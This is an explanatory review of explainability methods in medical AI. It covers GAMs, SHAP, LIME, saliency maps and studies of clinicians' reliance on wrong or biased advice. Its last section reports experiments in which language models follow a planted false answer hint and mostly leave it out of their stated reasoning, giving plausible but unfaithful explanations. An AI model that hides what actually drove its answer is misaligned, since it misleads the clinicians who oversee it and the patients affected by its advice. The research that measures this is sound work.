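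Twenty years later, the GAM showed the asthma pattern again, along with two similar patterns that the original project had not recognised. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier and more intensive care. Another curve showed that no patient had a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120, apparently because the records coded every normal rate as zero.

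Whether the asthma pattern is an error depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the unrepaired model suits a health insurer that wants to predict deaths under usual care. The model needs repair before a doctor uses it to choose treatment.

Someone with medical knowledge still has to interpret the curves, which gets harder as the model grows. The same team built a model of hospital readmission with more than 4,000 terms, so for each of three patients they presented only the six terms that added most to the risk. An expert can inspect any part of such a model, but nobody will follow the whole calculation.

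### Explanations added afterwards

Deep neural networks and combinations of hundreds of decision trees have no short list of weights or curves to read. Post-hoc methods summarize these models in simpler terms, and the type of summary depends on the method.

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, divides a prediction among the patient's features. It uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Suppose a model's baseline risk of death is 10%. A high lactate (often a sign that the tissues are short of oxygen) raises the prediction to 20% on its own, old age alone raises it to 14%, and the two together raise it to 30%. SHAP has to divide the 20-point increase between lactate and age, but each one's share depends on which one the calculation adds first.

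| Order | Credit to lactate | Credit to age |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 10 points (10% to 20%) | 10 points (20% to 30%) |
| Age first | 16 points (14% to 30%) | 4 points (10% to 14%) |
| Average | 13 points | 7 points |

SHAP takes the average, so lactate gets 13 points and age gets 7. The credits always add up to the difference between the baseline and the prediction. Alone, lactate would add 10 points and age would add 4. The other 6 come from the combination, and SHAP splits them equally. A doctor who sees only "13 and 7" can't tell that, in this model, a high lactate adds more risk for an old patient than for a young one.

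Real models have many more orders to average over. The 46 features in the pneumonia data can be ordered in more than 10^57 ways, so the software uses a sample of the orders or takes advantage of the particular model's structure. It also needs a way to calculate a prediction for "high lactate alone", because the model can't run without an age. Usually, it fills in ages from other patients and averages the predictions.

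The credits describe the model's arithmetic and don't show that lactate or age causes death. High lactate often accompanies shock, and a drug that lowered the lactate without treating the shock might do nothing for the patient. *To explain or not to explain?*, a 2022 article on decision support, warns that clinicians may wrongly infer causes from explanations that rest on correlations. For an asthmatic patient with pneumonia, SHAP could correctly give asthma a negative credit, but a doctor who concluded that asthma protects against death would be badly misled. The credits also don't show that 30% is the right risk, because 13 and 7 would still add up if the laboratory had mixed up two blood samples.

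LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, builds a local surrogate, a simple model that imitates the opaque model for patients similar to the one in question. The software makes many altered copies of the patient's data and runs the opaque model on each. It then fits a linear formula to the results, counting the copies closest to the original data most heavily. The explanation consists of the formula's weights, which depend on how the software alters the copies and what counts as close, so two reasonable settings can give different explanations of the same prediction.

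Saliency maps, the usual method for images, colour the parts of a scan that most affect the model's output. The basic version calculates a gradient for each pixel, which is how much the model's score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Grad-CAM does a similar calculation at a late layer of the network and produces a coarser patch of colour. These maps show where the important pixels are but not what the network does with them. In an example from Rudin, a photograph of a husky has essentially the same map for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". A map can still alert a developer to a gross fault. Rudin cites a network for reading X-rays that relied on the word "portable" in the image, which indicated the type of equipment, and she thinks any explanation would have exposed this.

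A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would reverse the prediction, such as "with a lactate of 2 instead of 4, the software would not have flagged this patient". This is easy to understand, but several changes may reverse the same prediction, and the smallest may be impossible, such as making the patient ten years younger. The explanation also describes only how the software's output would change. The patient might be in just as much danger after their lactate came down.

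A prototype model explains a prediction by showing how the case resembles earlier ones. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (Moffett, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) tested a mammography model called IAIA-BL, which compares the edge of a breast mass with stored examples of smooth, blurred and spiky edges. It calculates the risk of cancer from the similarities, so it is interpretable by design and doesn't rely on a post-hoc explanation. Radiologists classify edges in the same terms, so they can look at the stored examples and disagree with the model. However, *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 101 papers that use prototypes in medical imaging and found that only 26 provided explicit explanations by parts or cases. Only four of those tested whether the explanations were faithful.

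### How these methods fail

A faithful explanation of a model's output should change when the model is badly damaged. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on trained image networks by replacing the learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and drawing a new saliency map at each step. Maps from plain gradients and from Grad-CAM changed. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients, did not change even when every weight was random. A method that combines it with Grad-CAM failed in the same way.

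In a second test, the team shuffled the labels before training, so the networks could only memorise their training images and did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the picture. Its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines the objects in any image without a trained model. People found the maps convincing because the outline of a bird looks like a good reason for the answer "bird".

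Adebayo and colleagues used everyday photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothes, but medical researchers also use the method that failed. Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, chose Guided Backpropagation as one of two post-hoc methods for retinal photographs because earlier work had found it good at locating the damage from diabetes. It may well be good at that, since small haemorrhages also have edges, but a map that highlights the haemorrhages doesn't show that the model used them.

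Correlated features cause a different kind of failure. Urea and creatinine in the blood both rise when the kidneys fail. If an opaque model uses only urea, a surrogate that uses creatinine can reproduce most of its predictions and still give the wrong reason for them. A doctor who then corrects a mistyped creatinine value will expect the predicted risk to change, but it won't. Rudin gives the example of models that predict rearrest, which may use age and criminal history but not race. Because race is correlated with both, an explanation based on race could match the model's predictions well and lead a defendant to believe, wrongly, that his race had determined the prediction. Correlation is also a problem for SHAP, because filling in values from other patients can create combinations that no real patient has.

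Different explanation methods can also disagree about the same model. Moffett and colleagues applied Grad-CAM and a modified version, Grad-CAM++, to the same opaque mammography network. On images from iCAD, a software company, 16% of the strongly highlighted area lay inside the box around the mass for one method and 43% for the other. A radiologist looking at the two maps could not tell which was closer to the truth. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, lists instability and this kind of inconsistency among the main weaknesses of explanations in its field.

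Usually nobody knows the correct explanation of an opaque model's output, so post-hoc explanation methods can't be checked against it. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* by applying the methods to a model that was already interpretable. They trained an explainable boosting machine, a kind of GAM, to identify people who had had a heart attack among 442,067 respondents to an American health survey. They then read each feature's importance directly from the model and checked whether the post-hoc methods ranked the features in the same order.

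The general-purpose version of SHAP ranked about 86% of feature pairs correctly with 25 samples and about 93% with 500. LIME ranked about 81% correctly regardless of the number of samples, and only about six of its top ten features belonged in the top ten. These rankings are averages over the whole population, so they don't show how inaccurate the explanation for one patient might be.

Programming mistakes can also make explanations wrong. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports that the obvious way of reading LIME's output reversed every local model, so features that raised the prediction seemed to lower it. The researchers caught the mistake during development, but a hospital that buys a finished product would struggle to notice a similar one.

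### Should doctors use opaque models at all?

Rudin concludes that people should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. She argues that a post-hoc explanation can never be completely faithful, because if it matched the opaque model exactly, nobody would need the opaque model. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, the user can't tell which 10% of cases it gets wrong. This is a strong argument against LIME and other methods that imitate the model. It is weaker against SHAP, because the credits of 13 and 7 in the example describe the model accurately, though incompletely.

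Her practical arguments don't depend on that point. Doctors often need to adjust a score for something that isn't in the data, and they have no good way to judge how far to adjust an opaque one. Complicated models also tend to need many inputs. If people mistype 1% of entries, more than half of 130-entry forms will contain a mistake.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam agreed in a 2021 article that current post-hoc explanations can't justify decisions about single patients, but they proposed a different remedy. They wanted developers to validate models thoroughly in many populations, and would accept an opaque model that had passed. Cinà, Röber and colleagues, who disagree with them, summarise their reasoning in *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022). By this account, explanations can help to describe how a model behaves in general, but a doctor often can't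 judge whether the explanation of one prediction is sensible, and falls back on intuition.

Cinà and colleagues reply that this problem mostly concerns images. If a map highlights a kidney, the doctor doesn't know whether the model responded to the kidney or to something else in the same place. In a health record, each input has a plain meaning, so a doctor who learns that glucose and body mass index drove a prediction can judge whether that makes sense. This is only a partial answer, because a prediction can rest on sensible inputs and still be wrong, and only experiments can show whether doctors catch errors this way. But it does address the asthma case, since a doctor who saw that asthma had lowered a patient's predicted risk would probably object.

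The asthma case also shows a gap in validation. Testing the neural networks on more records of the same kind would not have exposed the pattern, because it was true in those records and made the predictions more accurate. A silent trial would have missed it too, since doctors would have kept sending asthmatic patients to intensive care. The harm would have appeared only after the predictions began to change whom hospitals admitted, when patients were already suffering it. So an expert should read the model, or the best available account of its general behaviour, before any trial in which its predictions affect care. Ghassemi and her co-authors could accept this, because their objection is to explanations of single predictions.

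### How much accuracy does an interpretable model give up?

Rudin argues that interpretable models are not necessarily less accurate. She makes the claim mainly about data with meaningful features, such as laboratory results, and more cautiously about images. In her work on failures in New York's electricity grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped her team more than the choice of algorithm did, because it led them to faults in the data that they could correct.

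If she is right, a hospital often has no reason to accept an opaque model. The table compares AUROCs from three of the studies above, using the best opaque model when a study tested several.

| Study | What the model predicts | Interpretable | Opaque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caruana and colleagues | Death from pneumonia | 0.858 | 0.849 |
| Caruana and colleagues | Readmission within 30 days | 0.783 | 0.784 |
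| Bin Tareaf and colleagues | Past heart attack | 0.843 | 0.844 |
| Moffett and colleagues | Edge of a breast mass, Duke (original hospital) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Moffett and colleagues | The same, Emory University | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Moffett and colleagues | The same, iCAD images | 0.70 | 0.72 |

In the first three rows, which don't involve analysing images, the interpretable model loses almost no performance. Bin Tareaf and colleagues compared ten models and found AUROCs within 0.005 of one another. Removing two inputs that tend to follow a diagnosis of heart disease had lowered every model's AUROC by about 0.05, so the choice of inputs mattered about ten times as much as the choice of model. But their data came from a telephone survey, whereas a hospital record can contain thousands of measurements. The readmission data, with 3,956 features per patient, are a closer match, but that comparison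 is more than ten years old. Baydili and colleagues similarly conclude in their 2026 review that machine learning has not consistently beaten well-specified statistical models.

Other comparisons find that interpretable models predict less accurately than opaque ones. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, an opaque model had an AUROC of 0.917, against 0.900 for a GAM, so it would rank 17 more of every 1,000 pairs correctly. The researchers also built new predictors from the post-hoc explanations alone. These did nearly as well as the opaque model, which suggests that the explanations captured most of what the model had learned and counts somewhat against Rudin's pessimism about them. *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (2025) reports that an opaque model predicted falls in hospital better than an interpretable score.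 The score was still substantially better than the tool the hospitals already used, and it fitted into their existing routine.

An expert can also edit an interpretable model, but this advantage is easy to overstate. With one threshold for everyone, the boosting machine in the heart attack study detected 75% of the women's past heart attacks and 89% of the men's. Editing its curves and baselines closed nearly all of the gap, but so did setting separate thresholds for women and men, which works just as well with an opaque model.

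There is less evidence for images. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, found that only 21 of 371 studies used models designed to be interpretable. In the mammography study, which Rudin co-authored, both the interpretable and the opaque model did much worse outside the original hospital. The opaque model did slightly better there, but the difference was within the margin of error. Djoumessi and colleagues trained a network that scores small overlapping squares of a retinal photograph separately and averages the scores. Its AUROC for early diabetic eye disease was 0.904, which they describe as comparable to a standard network's.

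*Interpretable polyp classification via end-to-end Concept Bottleneck Models with vision-language concept alignment* tested a model that identifies named visual features of a bowel growth and then classifies the growth from those features. The model's F1 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV, was 95.2%, compared with 95.0% for an opaque network. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −2.6 to +3.1 percentage points, so the interpretable model could be a little worse.

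These image models are also less interpretable than a point score. A doctor can see which square of the retina scored highly, or which stored mass resembles the new one, but nobody can follow how the deep network computes the score or the resemblance. At Emory, practically all of the mammography model's strong activation fell inside the box around the mass, but the model still often misclassified the edge, with an AUROC of only 0.63.

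Developers of models that work on health records should therefore try an interpretable model first and justify using anything more complicated. Rudin suggests requiring any organisation that introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A hospital could then see whether the opaque model raises AUROC by 0.001 or 0.017, and decide whether that improvement justifies making a pattern like the asthma rule harder to find.

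## Do explanations help clinicians catch a system's errors?

The FDA's fourth criterion and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act both rely on clinicians to judge a system's advice for themselves, and explanations are supposed to help them do so. If explanations work, clinicians who see them should follow correct advice more often and wrong advice less often. If clinicians follow all advice more often, the explanations have increased their trust without improving their judgment.

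Researchers call the goal appropriate reliance, meaning that the clinician follows the system when it is right and ignores it when it is wrong. Automation bias usually leads to over-reliance, which is following wrong advice. Under-reliance is ignoring correct advice.

These definitions need adjusting when the advice is a number, because an estimate can be slightly wrong and still useful. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) compare the model's error with the clinician's. Suppose a clinician puts a pregnancy at 140 days and the model puts it at 154. If the true figure is 152, the clinician should move towards the model's estimate, and staying at 140 is under-reliance. If the true figure is 144, the clinician was already closer, so moving towards the model's estimate is over-reliance. Oddly, this means that a clinician who moves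 from 140 to exactly 144 has over-relied despite reaching the right answer.

A test of whether explanations help clinicians catch errors has to include some wrong advice and compare the same advice with and without an explanation. A rise in average accuracy is not enough evidence. If a system is right 90% of the time and a clinician alone is right 75% of the time, the clinician can reach 90% by copying every answer, including the wrong ones.

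### A heatmap that pointed at the bones

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan ran a test that meets both conditions and published it in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states took part. Each read nine short case descriptions of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinician judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were present.

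The clinicians assessed the first two vignettes without AI, to measure their accuracy on their own. The next six vignettes included a model's predictions, and the last included advice from an imaginary colleague. The team randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heatmap (a saliency map) with each prediction and the other 231 to see only the prediction. Three of the six AI vignettes used models that the team had deliberately biased, according to *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), a summary on AHRQ PSNet, the US government's patient-safety site.

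The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how one of the biased models gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The team trained the model to recognise age from X-rays and then presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, rather than the lungs. Pneumonia is a lung infection, so a clinician who understood the heatmap had good reason to reject the prediction.

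| What the clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from no model |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 73% | |
| Sound model, prediction only | 76% | +2.9 points |
| Sound model with heatmap | 77% | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, prediction only | 62% | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | 64% | −9.1 points |

Biased models lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11 percentage points, far more than sound models raised it. Heatmaps reduced that loss by only about 2 points, and Healthcare Dive reports that this improvement was not significant. Accuracy fell mainly because clinicians more often diagnosed diseases that patients didn't have (lower specificity).

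Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had chosen heatmaps with faults it considered obvious and had expected clinicians to notice them. The result is more troubling than the failures of saliency maps in earlier experiments, where some maps had little to do with the model, because here clinicians had a useful warning in the heatmaps and still followed the advice.

The study was an online survey with no real patient at risk, and the participants were younger than average for their professions. They were clinicians who decide on treatment, and specialists in reading images might have understood the heatmaps better. But such a tool would advise hospital physicians, so it would help little if only specialists could spot the problem.

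### Explanations that help some clinicians and hinder others

Nicolson and colleagues studied a different kind of explanation, in which a prototype-based model shows similar parts of earlier images. They asked nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician in Britain to estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. The participants assessed 65 images in each of three stages, at least a day apart. The first stage showed only the image, the second added the model's estimate, and the third added its explanation.

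The clinicians' mean error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they could see the model's estimate. It fell further, to 14.3 days, with explanations, but this second drop was far from statistically significant. Ten people are too few to rule out a modest benefit from explanations, but everybody completed the stages in the same order, so practice alone could account for the 1.4-day difference.

Individual results varied more than the average suggests. With explanations, six participants' errors shrank by up to 7.1 days, and four participants' errors grew by up to 4.6 days. One of the four wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" and stopped looking at its predictions. Participants who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, but the team could not use age, experience or earlier opinions of AI to predict who these participants would be. A hospital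 therefore couldn't easily decide in advance which staff should see explanations.

Explanations also had no significant effect on reliance. The clinicians relied on the model appropriately on 65.8% of images without explanations and 69.2% with them. In the last stage, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance, the opposite of the problem in Michigan. The model's mean error was only 9.4 days, so most of these clinicians would have been more accurate if they had copied it. But sonographers normally date a pregnancy by measuring the fetus, and nobody had trained them to do it by eye, so they might treat advice on their ordinary work differently.

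### The studies that found a benefit

Many other studies report that explanations help. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of the 34 that explicitly measured the effect on clinicians' decisions or accuracy, 23 found an improvement, six had mixed results, four found no effect and one found harm.

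That count overstates how much explanations help. The review included some studies that compared AI with explanations to no AI, and others that compared it to AI without explanations. Studies of the first type can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the prediction.

In one study that the review counts as positive, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They made the correct diagnosis 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map. The prediction therefore accounted for 5.2 of the 6 percentage points gained, and the remaining 0.8 was not statistically significant. Of the decisions that the neurosurgeons changed because of the saliency map, 31% were changes for the worse.

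The studies are also small, with ten clinicians or fewer in about two-thirds of them. Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight as having a low risk of bias, and two of those had discouraging results. In one, 45 emergency physicians used a model with heatmaps on real patients' chest X-rays and did not change their diagnoses. In the other, 28 clinicians working on breast cancer were less accurate with more detailed explanations than with the simplest version of the advice.

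*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) included only studies with at least 30 participants. Thirteen of them tested whether explanations changed clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that performance got worse. The two reviews cover different fields, which may explain some of the gap between 5 of 13 here and 23 of 34 in the other review. But chance affects the results of small studies more, so the larger studies are the better guide.

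Only six of the 51 imaging studies explicitly tested whether explanations protected clinicians from the AI's errors. Two found that they did, two found the reverse, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the negative studies, ten clinicians accepted 86% of the AI's predictions, although the researchers had deliberately included misclassified cases. Ud Din and colleagues also describe a much larger experiment, which they excluded because people had drawn the explanations by hand. It covered 2,760 decisions by 92 radiologists, and neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numbers reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions.

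Clinicians may not look harder at an explanation when the system's advice is unsafe. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* describes an experiment in which doctors examined a mannequin, reviewed the data of six simulated patients with sepsis, and prescribed fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure. Some of the AI's recommendations were unsafe. According to Ud Din and colleagues, the doctors paid no more attention to the explanations for these than to the explanations for safe ones. This suggests that the doctors weren't using the explanations to find errors, though they may still have noticed the danger, since a doctor can reject an absurd dose without reading the reasons for it.

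Jackson and colleagues conclude that individual clinicians often could not reliably tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. Still, in the studies that measured it, clinicians agreed with wrong advice less often than with right advice, and experts were harder to mislead than less experienced colleagues. In two studies, explanations lowered clinicians' trust when the advice was wrong, but in three others they made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

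One experiment in the same review is relevant to the FDA's concern about urgent decisions. Time limits made clinicians less accurate when they worked alone. With AI help, clinicians under time pressure did as well as those without a limit, because they relied on the system. This reliance helps when the system is right but would be dangerous when it is wrong.

Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, found similarly mixed results in a review of 140 studies, 53 of which featured explanations or displays of uncertainty. Of those 53, 38 reported that these features made the AI easier to interpret or improved accuracy, and 22 reported that some formats caused problems such as extra mental effort or over-reliance. Because these counts total 60, at least seven studies reported both.

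A clearer or more popular explanation format does not necessarily lead to better decisions. Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, had 22 doctors diagnose 40 lung cases each with a conversational AI that presented its explanations as decision trees, flowcharts, tables or highlighted text. The format changed how long the doctors took and how much they trusted the system, with trust highest for highlighted text, but it had no significant effect on accuracy. The study could hardly have detected such an effect, because the doctors chose from only three possible answers and were right more than 95% of the time even when the AI made more mistakes. It also had no comparison group working without explanations.

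### Wrong advice from language models

A language model can write out reasons for any diagnosis, including a wrong one. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested how such reasons affect the accuracy of 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. The team randomly assigned them to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from the language model GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis. The researchers did not remove GPT-4's mistakes from the output.

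Step-by-step reasoning gave the best results. Radiologists who saw it were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis. But they also received better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning, compared with 75% when it gave a single diagnosis and 65% for the first diagnosis when it gave a list.

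The researchers tried to separate the two effects. When they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4 was right, the step-by-step group still did best. But when they kept only the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, that group had no significant advantage. The second analysis may be too strict, because it leaves out many of the cases where AI made the most difference.

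When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed the diagnosis 30% of the time. Those who saw a single diagnosis followed it 25% of the time if the accompanying remarks were correct and 31% if they were not. So radiologists who saw the reasoning were no better at rejecting a wrong diagnosis than those who saw almost no explanation.

Radiologists who saw the list of alternatives still followed a wrong first suggestion between 63% and 80% of the time. Some of the difference between the list format and step-by-step reasoning may come from the cases, because GPT-4 got seven wrong with the list and four with step-by-step reasoning.

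In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, when GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis through faulty reasoning, 94.0% of the step-by-step group agreed with it, compared with 90.8% when the reasoning was sound. This counts against the researchers' belief that step-by-step reasoning works by letting physicians check the logic. Many physicians may have known the answer already, but there is no sign here that faulty reasoning made them less likely to agree.

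References can mislead in the same way. Chanda, Wies and colleagues built CORA, an assistant that answers questions about skin disease and cites passages from guidelines and a textbook (*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 2026). Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They then saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

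In 48 cases, a physician began with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The difference is very large, but it rests on few decisions. The researchers also didn't assign good and bad citations at random. A physician who already half believed CORA might have judged its sources more generously. In that case, the belief would partly explain why the physician thought the sources supported CORA.

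Adding sources may not be enough to help clinicians catch a system's errors. A passage can discuss the right disease without supporting the answer, and checking whether it does takes effort. Training may not be enough either. Chanda and colleagues cite an earlier study in which flawed suggestions from a language model lowered the accuracy of physicians who had received training in AI.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that lists of possible diagnoses from a language model helped less experienced physicians identify rare blood diseases, but did not help specialists. Biased output removed much of the benefit, and step-by-step reasoning did not restore it.

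### What else might work

Instead of explaining its advice, a system could show how certain the advice is. Jackson and colleagues found only two studies of this. In the first, showing the AI's certainty improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the AI displayed high certainty, possibly because they stopped checking. In the second, explanations of low-certainty advice helped experts but not other clinicians. The displayed certainty also needs to be well calibrated. A model that mistakes old age for pneumonia could diagnose pneumonia with high certainty in every patient over 80.

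The system could also withhold its advice when its confidence is low. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* examined this approach on chest X-rays of patients who might have acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. The model was often right about X-rays on which physicians lacked confidence, and physicians were more accurate on those where the model's confidence was low. When the model read every X-ray first and physicians read the ones it had classified with low confidence, the combination was more accurate than either alone.

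This protects physicians from the model's least confident advice. But confident mistakes still get through unless someone also checks the X-rays it reads with high confidence, and checking those brings back automation bias.

In one study reviewed by Jackson and colleagues, people agreed with an AI more often when its output was worded as an instruction than when it was a neutral description of the situation. Neutral wording might therefore reduce over-reliance, but it could also lead clinicians to ignore more good advice.

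Another proposal is to make clinicians commit to their own view before they see the system's, so that they have something to compare the advice with and cannot simply adopt it. The evidence so far is not encouraging. Jackson and colleagues found one study that compared the two orders, and clinicians performed better when they saw the advice first. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which language-model advice improved diagnosis compared with conventional reference sources, whether it was given as a first or a second opinion.

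Those results concern overall accuracy, which early advice will usually raise if most of the advice is good. They don't show which order better protects clinicians from bad advice. Chanda and colleagues had every physician answer first, and when CORA was wrong, the physicians still abandoned 17 of their 48 correct answers. They might have made more of these errors if they had seen CORA's answer first, but the study had no group that did.

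The two imaging studies that found a safety benefit made clinicians compare alternatives. One presented the evidence for and against a diagnosis, and ten clinicians became more accurate and better at judging when to trust the system. The other showed 16 clinicians similar past cases instead of a heatmap, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. This approach could plausibly help because clinicians have to weigh the alternatives and can't just glance at a heatmap. But the studies had few participants and the accuracy gain was small, so the approach needs a larger trial that includes plenty of wrong advice.

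## Do a language model's stated reasons show how it reached its advice?

A language model can produce an explanation without SHAP or a saliency map because it writes its own reasons, often without being asked. Many models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, called a chain of thought. This text reads like a colleague thinking aloud, so readers, including researchers, easily take it for the process that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,000 papers on the technique, including 35 about medical AI. Of those 35, 14 based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the written steps show how the model works.

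Suppose a patient arrives with chest pain, and a language model recommends a scan for a blood clot in the lung. Its stated reasons are a recent long flight and a fast pulse. These reasons are plausible if a doctor finds them convincing. They are correct if the patient took the flight and has a fast pulse, and if both make a clot more likely. They are faithful only if they led the model to recommend the scan.

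Suppose the referral letter also contained the words "probable clot", and the model would have recommended the scan for any patient with such a letter. Its reasons would still be plausible and correct, but they would not be faithful. This patient comes to no harm. But if the next patient's letter also suggests a clot and is wrong, the model will recommend an unnecessary scan and give other reasons for it. The hospital doctor will not be able to tell from those reasons that the model is only repeating the letter.

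### Deleting the evidence and planting a hint

Nobody can judge faithfulness from the text alone, so researchers change the question and see whether the answer changes. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* with ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, using 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Each model had to give up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question, and then choose an answer. The team then blacked out the content of each step in the question, one step at a time, and asked again. If the model needed that piece of evidence, its answer should have changed.

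It changed about 10% of the time. Accuracy started between 86% and 92% and fell by only one to five percentage points on average.

The team also reports that deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong, and takes this as a sign that the models invented their reasons after reaching their answers. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the first rate covers only the questions a model initially got wrong, which for ChatGPT were 8 of the 100. For Claude and Gemini, the difference between the two rates could be due to chance.

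In another experiment, the team left the evidence unchanged and added a line naming one of the options as the correct answer. When this hint was false, ChatGPT chose the named option in 74% of cases, Claude in 80% and Gemini in 85%. ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 92% to 27%. The explanations from ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, while Claude's mentioned it in 51% of cases. The software that searched for these mentions may have missed subtle ones, although it made no mistakes in the sample the team checked by hand.

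Developers train models to follow instructions, and the hint resembled one, so it is unsurprising that the models followed it. Their failure to acknowledge the hint is more worrying. Hospital records contain many hints, such as a colleague's provisional diagnosis or the reason given on a request form. If one of them is wrong and the model adopts it, the doctor needs to know that the advice relied on it, but an explanation made of textbook reasons hides this.

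A subtler cue had almost no effect. When the team showed the models three worked examples in which the right answer was always option B, the models wrongly chose B at most 2% of the time. Barez and colleagues describe an earlier test of this kind in which the accuracy of older models fell by as much as 36%. Newer models have replaced all three that Afolabi and colleagues tested, so the exact percentages may not hold for current products.

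### Are explanations less faithful when the answer is right?

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, deleted evidence in a similar way, using six other models and 150 questions from the same exam collection. Each model answered a question and listed the clinical concepts behind its answer, usually five. The team removed the explicit mention of one concept at a time from the question and asked again. They then calculated a causal faithfulness score:

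cited concepts whose removal changed the answer ÷ all cited concepts

One question described a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a malformed heart, whose mother had taken lithium and had a history of alcohol problems. GPT-4o-mini answered low parathyroid hormone, because it judged that the baby had DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder. Removing the heart defect changed the answer, but removing the facial features or the mother's history did not. The model had also cited DiGeorge syndrome and low parathyroid hormone as reasons, and removing either one changed the answer. The score was therefore 0.60, since removing three of the five cited reasons changed the answer. It is unclear what removing the syndrome or the hormone level means, because both are the model's conclusions rather than findings in the case.

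The six models' average score was 0.233, so fewer than one in four cited concepts passed the test. The average was lower for correct answers (0.212) than for wrong ones (0.398). Bolla and colleagues infer that a model can reach the right answer by a shortcut and then give plausible clinical reasons for it.

The study's data suggest that unstable answers explain this result. An unstable answer will change after almost any edit, so it will get a high score even if the stated reasons are worthless. Wrong answers are probably less stable than right ones. Consistent with this, scores were lower when a model gave the same answer on repeated runs, and higher on hard questions. The team also reworded each question without changing its clinical content, so the effect of rewording can be compared with the effect of the other edits.

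| Model | Deletions of a cited concept that changed the answer | Rewordings that changed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (smaller version) | 33% | 14% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% |
| MedGemma | 23% | 10% |
| GLM-4.7 | 28% | 30% |
| MiniMax | 13% | 14% |
| OpenBioLLM | 28% | 51% |

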